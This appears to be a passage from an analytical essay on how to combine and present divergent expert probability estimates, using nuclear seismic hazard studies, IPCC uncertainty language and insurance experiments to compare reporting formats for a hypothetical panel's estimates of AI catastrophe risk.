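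The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 plant sites in that region. At the NRC's suggestion, power companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to study 56 of the sites separately. Sobel (1994) describes Livermore's method in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. Eleven experts mapped earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in them, and five others estimated how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. Livermore paired every expert in the first group with every expert in the second and ran simulations for each of the 55 pairs. EPRI put its earthquake experts into six teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the models of ground motion.

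For most sites, the two studies gave very different mean hazards, with Livermore's the higher, but their medians were much closer. The US Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, issued *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) to tell its engineers how to handle this discrepancy. At its Savannah River site in South Carolina, the department found that the means differed extremely but the medians generally agreed. Its working group noted that the studies shared some experts and had broadly similar inputs. The studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty.

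### What one expert can do to a mean

At a typical site, more than 85% of Livermore's simulations gave a hazard below their mean, which is the figure a reader would probably take as the result. At Savannah River, the highest of 2,750 simulated curves supplied 13% of the mean, so it must have been about 360 times the mean. The highest estimates raised the mean here, as they do on the five-forecaster panel.

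Much of the gap between the two studies came from one of the five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5. For shaking of 0.2 g at a typical site, the department found that Livermore's median hazard was 1.67 times EPRI's with Expert 5 included and 1.06 times without. Expert 5 was in a fifth of all the pairs, which was enough to shift even a median.

In this case, analysts could check whether the outlier was right by comparing the models with measurements from earthquakes in the eastern United States. The department reports that Expert 5's model fitted particularly badly for slow shaking, and Expert 5 later revised it. Critics also found that some of the EPRI teams seemed to have underestimated how often earthquakes happen.

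The department's rules required mean hazards, but its working group trusted neither study's mean. Its interim solution started from the two studies' median curves, with Expert 5 left out. For a required yearly probability, such as 1 in 1,000, engineers read the acceleration off each curve, took the geometric mean of the two, and multiplied it by 1.8 to allow for uncertainty. If the curves gave 0.10 g and 0.16 g, for example, the geometric mean would be about 0.13 g and the plant would have to withstand about 0.23 g. One draft of the rule put Expert 5 back in, and a reviewer objected that this raised the result by 25% to 40%. The published rule left Expert 5 out. The safety margin was a stated number that anyone could challenge, and it didn't depend on how extreme the highest expert was.

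### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 and 1993, Livermore questioned its experts again. The original questionnaires had used a standard formula, log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. Experts had to estimate a and b for each zone and say how uncertain they were about both.

Small errors in these two numbers can combine into a large error in the estimated earthquake rate. With a = 4 and b = 1, the formula gives one magnitude-7 earthquake every 1,000 years, but with a = 4.2 and b = 0.8, it gives one every 25 years. An expert could find both changes plausible without noticing that the result would conflict with 300 years of historical records.

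The second time, Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them earthquake records, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel reports that their uncertainty shrank considerably while their preferred values hardly changed. These answers alone cut the mean hazard for shaking of 0.2 g by a factor of about five. Together with new answers about ground motion, they cut it by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. So better questions about uncertainty can lower a mean severalfold even when the experts' best estimates hardly change.

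### An integrator instead of a vote

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that studies differed mainly because of their procedures rather than technical disagreements. One weakness was that so many people shared responsibility for the combined result that nobody was clearly accountable for it.

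Under the committee's procedure, one person or a small team, called the integrator, takes responsibility for the result. The integrator has to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would hold if they did the study themselves. The result should show where opinion is centred, how it is distributed, and how far defensible views extend. For most questions the integrator can read the literature and talk to specialists. Only the most complex and disputed questions need a formal panel.

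Members of such a panel have to evaluate every serious model, including those they dislike. Each member gives a personal estimate and says how uncertain it is, then estimates what the wider scientific community would conclude from the same information. An expert can therefore defend a personal estimate while acknowledging that most colleagues would give a higher one.

Budnitz and colleagues don't require consensus, and they warn integrators not to force it. On difficult questions, experts rarely believe the same value or share the same probability distribution. They can more easily agree that a distribution fairly represents the panel, or that it fairly represents the whole scientific community. The committee aimed for agreement about the community, but the integrator can finish the job without it. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model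 they would use, but when they spread weights over all the models, the weights were remarkably similar.

The procedure also lets the integrator reduce an outlier's weight. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 20%. If only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, the committee considers 1% fairer. If the developer on the five-forecaster panel also had a weight of 1%, and the other four shared the remaining 99% equally, the panel's mean would fall from 4.7% to just over 1%.

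But the committee counts an expert as an outlier only if the expert's view is both far from the others' and unsupported by solid data or reasoning. Seismologists could apply the second condition to Expert 5 by looking at measurements. An integrator working on AI catastrophe would mostly have to judge arguments, and might find some more convincing just because they are familiar. Setting the weight at 1% also assumes that the share of experts who hold a view is a guide to how much it should count, which Keith rejects. That assumption makes more sense for describing scientific opinion than for finding the true risk.

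The procedure can also take weeks or more of each expert's time, according to CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter of the guide by Morgan, Keith and their co-authors.

### How the estimates held up

The committee hoped its procedure would give results that stayed stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. The earlier estimates that had prompted its work did not last. NRC's *Issue 199* describes a group of 29 plants for which the median chance of shaking stronger than their safety design assumed was 1 in 100,000 a year. Preliminary results from 2004 raised that median to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had changed their models of ground motion.

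At Savannah River, too, newer studies gave stronger shaking than the design standard derived from EPRI's study and Livermore's 1993 revision, according to *SRS Bedrock PSHA Design Basis Justification* (2005) by WSRC, the site's operator. The newer models assumed more frequent earthquakes around Charleston and accounted more fully for uncertainty about ground motion. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI later spent four years building a joint model of eastern earthquake sources to replace those from the 1980s. The NRC then asked plants to reassess their seismic hazards.

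The increases came from different models and newer data, so they don't show that Expert 5 was right. But Livermore's revision had brought the two studies closer together by lowering the higher estimate, and later estimates rose, so assessors shouldn't assume that two converging estimates are approaching the truth.

### Sixteen climate scientists, printed separately

For a 1995 study, Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists on questions including climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. They printed the 16 probability distributions side by side instead of combining them. Morgan was still showing the chart in 2014 as an example of how to present expert judgement.

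Most of the scientists' central estimates were between about 2°C and 4°C, with wide ranges around them. One scientist expected almost no warming and gave a very narrow range. Averaging all 16 scientists' estimates would have hidden that confident dissent.

On other questions, such as how different parts of the climate system would respond, Morgan and Keith found more disagreement than official consensus documents usually conveyed. CCSP makes a similar point about aerosols, tiny particles in the air that mostly cool the planet. The official range published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2007 looked too narrow next to individual experts' ranges. Morgan and Keith had also helped run the elicitation that produced the experts' ranges, so they were not neutral judges, but readers could compare the ranges themselves.

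### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC writes its reports by consensus among large teams of authors, and it assigns numerical ranges to the words it uses for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. To show why definitions matter, Morgan cites a test in which members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude among members.

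IPCC authors also rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge how much confidence the finding deserves. This judgment is separate from the finding's probability, so readers can learn when a probability rests on weak or disputed evidence. In 2007 the IPCC gave 3°C as its best estimate of climate sensitivity. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence supported different values.

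The likelihood words would work badly for AI catastrophe. The table gives the most specific IPCC term for each estimate on the five-forecaster panel.

| Panel member | Estimate | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| First generalist | 1 in 10 million | Exceptionally unlikely (0% to 1%) |
| Second generalist | 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely (0% to 1%) |
| First domain expert | 1 in 250 | Exceptionally unlikely (0% to 1%) |
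| Second domain expert | 3 in 100 | Extremely unlikely (0% to 5%) |
| Developer | 1 in 5 | Unlikely (0% to 33%) |

The three lowest estimates get the same words although they differ by a factor of 40,000. The terms also overlap, so an assessor could correctly report that all five forecasters consider a catastrophe "unlikely". The ratings of evidence and agreement would be more useful, because an assessor could print "limited evidence, low agreement" beside any band, and a minister would at least know not to treat it like a band for house fires.

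### What AI assessors don't have

Seismologists and climate scientists had ways to find out which experts were wrong. Instruments record how shaking weakens with distance, and the number of small earthquakes helps scientists estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has found a comparable rule for AI incidents.

Climate scientists can compare their models with past temperatures. CCSP describes an analysis that ran a simple climate model 80,000 times, compared the results with temperature records going back to 1856, and put climate sensitivity between 1.0°C and 9.2°C with 90% confidence. Researchers can repeat the analysis as better data arrive, but estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed slowly. A US scientific panel estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. The IPCC did not narrow its likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C until 2021.

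The earthquake experts also started out much closer to agreement. At a typical site, the two studies' medians differed by less than a factor of two, whereas the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for catastrophe in the 2022 tournament differed by factors of 6 to 35. An integrator for AI would also have to decide whether the informed community includes superforecasters, AI experts or both, and that choice would change the result. Unlike faults in the Earth's crust, which behave much the same from one decade to the next, AI systems change greatly within a year, so an integrator could hardly promise an estimate that would hold for five to ten years.

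## What a decision maker loses under each format

Officials will have to make some decisions about AI before anyone has an estimate that will hold for years. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a possible loss of $1 trillion. A regulator who wants the lowest expected cost should require the safeguard if the chance of the loss exceeds 1 in 1,000, because at that probability the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard.

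| If this member is right | Expected loss without the safeguard | Better choice | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generalist (1 in 10 million) | 0.0001C | Go without | C |
| Second generalist (1 in 10,000) | 0.1C | Go without | 0.9C |
| First domain expert (1 in 250) | 4C | Require it | 3C |
| Second domain expert (3 in 100) | 30C | Require it | 29C |
| Developer (1 in 5) | 200C | Require it | 199C |

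A decision maker who adds an unnecessary safeguard wastes at most C, but one who goes without a safeguard loses an extra 199C on average if the developer is right.

### One safeguard under each format

The panel's mean of 4.7% and its median of 0.4% are both above 1 in 1,000, so a regulator who saw either figure would require the safeguard. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.08%, and a regulator who saw only that figure would not require it. If the five members are equally likely to be right, the second regulator would save $1 billion but accept an expected loss of 46.8C, or nearly $47 billion.

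Someone who reads a consensus band can't see that the decision depended on the formula used to combine the estimates. The median falls in LL-6 and the averaged log-odds fall in LL-5. The border between those levels is 1 in 1,000, which is also where the safeguard starts to pay for itself, so the two bands would give the regulator clear but opposite answers.

The widest band includes the break-even point, so it doesn't show whether one member or four would require the safeguard. But a regulator who follows a worst-case rule would require it either way.

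Separate bands work well here. The generalists' whole band lies below 1 in 1,000 and the other two groups' bands lie above it, so the regulator can see that the decision depends on whether the generalists are right. This is partly luck, because if the break-even point were 1 in 100,000, it would fall inside the generalists' band, and the regulator couldn't tell whether one or both of them would go without the safeguard.

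An assessor who refuses to report probabilities could still ask the members whether they would require the safeguard, and report a vote of three to two in favor. The vote would look like a near tie, and the regulator wouldn't learn that the developer expects a loss 200 times the safeguard's cost, while the two who voted no think requiring the safeguard would waste at most its full cost.

### What it is worth to learn who is right

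The value of information is the amount by which a decision maker's expected cost falls if they can learn something before choosing. Suppose again that each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right. Without further information, the regulator should require the safeguard, at a cost of C. If the regulator could first find out whose probability was right, they would go without the safeguard whenever it was one of the generalists', and pay C in the other three cases. The expected cost would be

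(0.0001C + 0.1C + C + C + C) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.62C

so the information is worth about 0.38C, or $380 million if the safeguard costs $1 billion. That is the most the regulator should pay for it, if this is the only decision it would affect.

Learning who is right would tell a regulator the probability of the loss, but not whether it will happen. A regulator who knew whether it would happen would pay for the safeguard only in the 4.7% of cases where the loss was coming. That knowledge would be worth about 0.95C, but no research can provide it.

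Equal weights are an assumption, but the result is easy to adjust for other weights. As long as requiring the safeguard is the better choice without further information, learning who is right is worth roughly C times the probability that one of the generalists is right.

A regulator who sees only a consensus band can't make this calculation. The safeguard is worth its cost at every probability in LL-6 or LL-7, so a regulator given either band would see no value in research to find the exact figure. The same is true of LL-5, where every probability favours going without the safeguard. In each case, the regulator would turn down a study that could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

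The widest band puts almost no limit on what more information could be worth. If the regulator is sure the top of the band is right, more information is worth nothing. If they give the bottom a 99.5% chance and the top 0.5%, it is worth 0.995C. The band does not show which of these is closer to the truth.

With separate bands, the regulator can closely estimate what the information is worth. If one of the generalists is right, going without the safeguard saves between 0.9C and C. If the regulator gives each panel member equal weight, the chance that a generalist is right is 40%, so the information is worth between 0.36C and 0.40C. Giving each of the three groups equal weight instead lowers that range to between 0.30C and 0.33C.

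Real studies are sometimes wrong, and even a fairly accurate one could be useless here. Suppose a study classifies the risk as above or below 1 in 1,000 and is right nine times out of ten. A reassuring result would lower the panel's average estimate only from 4.7% to 1.1%, which is still 11 times the break-even point. The regulator would therefore require the safeguard whatever the study found. The study would have value only if its error rate were below about 0.8%, because a false reassurance can lead to such a large loss.

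The opposite is true of the more expensive precaution from earlier examples, which halves the risk, costs 4% of the damage and pays for itself only if the probability of catastrophe is above 8%. The panel's average is below 8%, so without further research a regulator would reject it. Learning for certain who is right would be worth 30% of the precaution's cost, and a study that is right nine times out of ten would still be worth about 20%. If the five estimates resemble the real range of possibilities, imperfect research is more useful for deciding whether to take an expensive precaution than for deciding whether to skip a cheap one.

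### How the loss depends on the decision

A regulator who enforces a limit on releases needs a rule that companies can't dispute after seeing the result. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the same five answers would block a release if the regulator takes their mean but permit it if the regulator averages their log-odds, so the regulator has to specify the formula in advance. Letting any one panel member block a release would remove the need for a formula, but larger panels would then block more systems, as with any rule based on the highest estimate.

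An assessor who publishes a single band could add one line with the number of members on each side of the limit.

Governments also rank risks against each other. Suppose five experts on pandemics all give a 1% chance of a catastrophe. Pandemics then rank above AI if a government compares medians (1% against 0.4%), but below it if the government compares means (1% against 4.7%). Either average could be reasonable, but using one for AI and the other for pandemics makes the ranking meaningless. Two risks in the same band can also differ almost tenfold, so the band doesn't show which is larger. The widest bands don't settle the ranking in this example either, because the pandemic estimate lies inside the band for AI.

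An organisation that funds research may gain more from resolving a smaller disagreement than the largest one. The two generalists differ by a factor of 1,000, but both would go without the safeguard, so finding out which of them is right would not change this decision. The second generalist and the first domain expert differ by just a factor of 40, but only the domain expert would require the safeguard. For the expensive precaution, the sevenfold difference between the second domain expert and the developer is the one that matters. A funder therefore needs the individual estimates and a list of the decisions that depend on them.

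An insurer has to choose a single probability to set a premium. To cover the loss of 1,000C, it would have to charge 46.8C using the panel's mean or 4C using its median, before profit and expenses. If the five forecasters are equally likely to be right, an insurer that charged 4C would lose about 43C on average. This matters mainly for smaller disasters, since no insurer could pay for the deaths of 800 million people.

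Courts also have to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under the US judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the official report on a system had given only LL-5, a company sued for skipping the safeguard could cite that in its defence. If the report had listed all five estimates, the plaintiff could show that three forecasters had put the risk high enough to justify the safeguard. Like insurance, liability works only if courts still function after the disaster and the company can pay.

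### Vague advice and conflicting advice

These calculations assume that decision makers use the numbers correctly. Psychologists and economists have tested how people react when two advisers give the same vague range and when each gives a different exact figure. The first case resembles a whole panel endorsing one band, and the second resembles panel members giving separate estimates.

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague advisers who agreed over two exact advisers who disagreed. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious of the advisers and forces people to disagree with at least one of them. When the possible outcome was bad, preferences were split almost evenly, though people still found the conflicting advisers less credible.

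Insurers are better test subjects than most volunteers because they price risks for a living. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries. They charged more for a risk when its probability was uncertain, and more when estimates of it conflicted than when the estimates were vague.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar experiment with 80 US insurers. Each insurer imagined covering 1,000 homes separately against fire, flood and hurricane, with a payout of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms gave them the yearly probability of damage, with a different kind of advice for each hazard. The insurers then stated the lowest yearly premium they would charge for each, before administrative costs. In the table, the average premium is the geometric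 mean, and the expected loss gives equal weight to 0.5% and 2%.

| Advice from the two firms | Expected loss per home | Average premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,000 | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,250 | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,250 | $1,668 | $1,925 |

Insurers charged 25% more on average for vague advice than for an agreed figure, and 30% more for conflicting advice. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer would have to charge 25% more just to cover the expected loss. The average premium was 28% above the expected loss both for an agreed figure and for vague advice, and 33% above it for conflicting advice. Cabantous and colleagues take the higher premiums as evidence that insurers dislike uncertainty about probabilities. They ran a second test to allow for the higher expected loss, but they put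 that loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250, which makes the insurers look more averse to uncertainty than they were.

When the firms disagreed, the median insurer charged $1,925, close to the $2,000 that the higher estimate alone would justify. In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, Viscusi (1997) similarly found that people given different estimates of an environmental risk gave far too much weight to the highest, whether the estimates came from government or industry.

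The US insurers' premiums didn't clearly confirm the French result that conflict is worse than vagueness. On average, they were only 4.5% higher for conflicting advice than for vague advice, a difference that chance could easily produce. For fire, the insurers charged 8% less when the firms disagreed than when both gave the range. For floods and hurricanes, they charged 9% and 14% more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

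The insurers' opinion of the firms also depended on the hazard. For house fires, which insurers have plenty of data on, all of them considered the firms competent when both said 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66% considered the firms competent when they agreed on an exact probability, 69% when they disagreed, and 80% when they gave the same range. About half the insurers thought it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact hurricane probability. The hurricane differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that professionals don't hold disagreement against experts when they know the data are poor. The data on AI catastrophe are surely more like those on hurricanes than those on house fires, so a narrow consensus band might make some officials more suspicious than open disagreement would.

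Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found nearly the opposite of the insurers' behaviour. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose between a sure loss and a risk of losing €1,000. When both experts put the risk at 10%, the students considered it as bad as a sure loss of €146. When both gave a range of 0% to 20%, the figure was €221. When one expert said 0% and the other 20%, it was €102, so the students were less worried by conflicting experts than by two who agreed on 10%.

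Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who sounded certain. In a second experiment, students in Rotterdam also treated the shared range as worse than a known 10% risk, but treated conflicting advice as roughly equivalent to a known risk. Both experiments used hypothetical money, and students may not behave like ministers. The Paris result still matters for anyone reporting a survey of AI experts, because some respondents answer exactly zero. If readers give those answers extra weight, printing every estimate could reassure them more than the evidence justifies. An assessor could make this less likely by asking respondents whether zero means impossible or very unlikely.

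The difference between vague and conflicting advice may also matter less outside the laboratory. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) reports that people treated the two alike when comparing either with a certain outcome. They strongly avoided a conflicting gamble only when the alternative was a vague one with the same numbers. A minister normally receives a report on a risk in only one format, so the choice between a shared range and separate estimates might hardly affect the decision.

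Uncertainty can affect buyers as well as insurers. *Insurance Demand under Ambiguity and Conflict for Extreme Risks*, a large survey of the French public, found that more than a quarter of respondents refused to buy insurance, and that people were more willing to buy when they knew the probability. If insurers charge more for a disputed risk and customers are less willing to buy cover, fewer people will be insured.

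### Trust, and choosing the estimate one likes

An assessor who prints conflicting estimates might damage readers' trust in all the experts. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, tested this with 100 British and American adults, who read two bloggers' estimates of, for example, the chance that a new medicine works. Readers rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when both said 30% to 70%, but at 24 when one said 30% and the other 70%. When the bloggers disagreed, readers also found the medicine and other options less attractive, treating them as if they had a 38% chance of success instead of 45%.

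In a second experiment, 195 people judged both kinds of advice about the medicine. Average credibility was 51 for the vague sources and 38 for the conflicting ones, but 36% of participants trusted the conflicting sources at least as much. Zhu and colleagues also varied the sources' occupations. Doctors who contradicted each other scored 51, slightly more than bloggers of no stated occupation who agreed on a range. So experts lose some trust when they disagree, but readers may still trust them more than other people who agree. In a third experiment, making up for the lost credibility also reduced the effect of conflict on people's choices. An assessor might achieve something similar by explaining why competent people disagree, for example because they have different views of how quickly governments would respond to small disasters.

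Other evidence is mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that sources seem less credible when experts split evenly over whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease than when they all agree that the link is uncertain. But in another study, readers of medical news expressed more trust when outside researchers raised the doubts than when the scientists behind the research did.

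Hiding the disagreement can also damage trust. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of messages about COVID-19 vaccines, concludes that confident messages can work well at first but do harm later if the confidence wasn't justified. The researchers advise communicators to consider whether people are likely to hear conflicting views elsewhere. People do hear conflicting views about AI catastrophe, because newspapers regularly print individual experts' estimates. A minister who received a narrow consensus band would probably find out about the disagreement, and might then distrust the assessor as well as the experts.

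Labels can also affect trust. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 320 people read an article where somebody disputed a scientist's claim. Readers trusted the scientist more if the critic had no expertise in the subject. If an assessor labels one band "AI experts" and another "generalists", many readers will probably discount the generalists unless the assessor also prints each group's forecasting record.

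Readers can also choose whichever estimate suits them. A minister who opposes regulation could quote the generalists, and one who favours it could quote the developer. But a single wide band doesn't prevent this. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which Dieckmann and colleagues gave people a range without explaining how likely the values inside it were. Some readers assumed that every value was equally likely and others that the middle was more likely, and their motives and worldviews influenced what they assumed. This influence weakened, and in one case disappeared, when a graph showed the correct distribution. This is another reason to print a dot for every expert, although the dots show only the spread of opinion.

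Researchers disagree about whether people's existing beliefs affect how they react to stated uncertainty. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four experiments and a test on the BBC News website, using topics such as climate change and immigration. Prior beliefs influenced how much readers trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, conclude that readers' response to uncertainty depends on whether the evidence fits what they already believe.

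None of this shows how a minister would react to the five-forecaster panel. The insurers' two modelling firms differed by a factor of four and the bloggers by little more than a factor of two, while the panel's estimates differ by a factor of two million. With a gap that large, readers may conclude that nobody knows, or ignore the numbers and trust whoever explains their reasons best. An assessor could test this cheaply by showing officials the same estimates in different formats and asking each whether they would require the safeguard.

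| Format | What it keeps | What it loses | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus band | One range to compare with a limit or another risk | Who disagrees, and what it is worth to find out who is right | Release limits and insurance prices, if the rule names the formula in advance |
| Widest band | The lowest and highest estimates | How many experts are on each side of a break-even point | Decisions that come out the same at both ends |
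| Separate bands | Which groups would make which choice | Differences within each group, and a single figure for ranking risks | Boards and parliaments that must decide whom to believe |
| Every estimate | Everything needed to calculate the value of information, apart from the weights | Brevity, and protection against readers who overrate a confident zero | Research funding, and small panels |
| No probability | Experts' reasons and the policies they agree on | Whether an expensive safeguard is worth its cost | Cheap measures that pay for themselves even if the risk is tiny |
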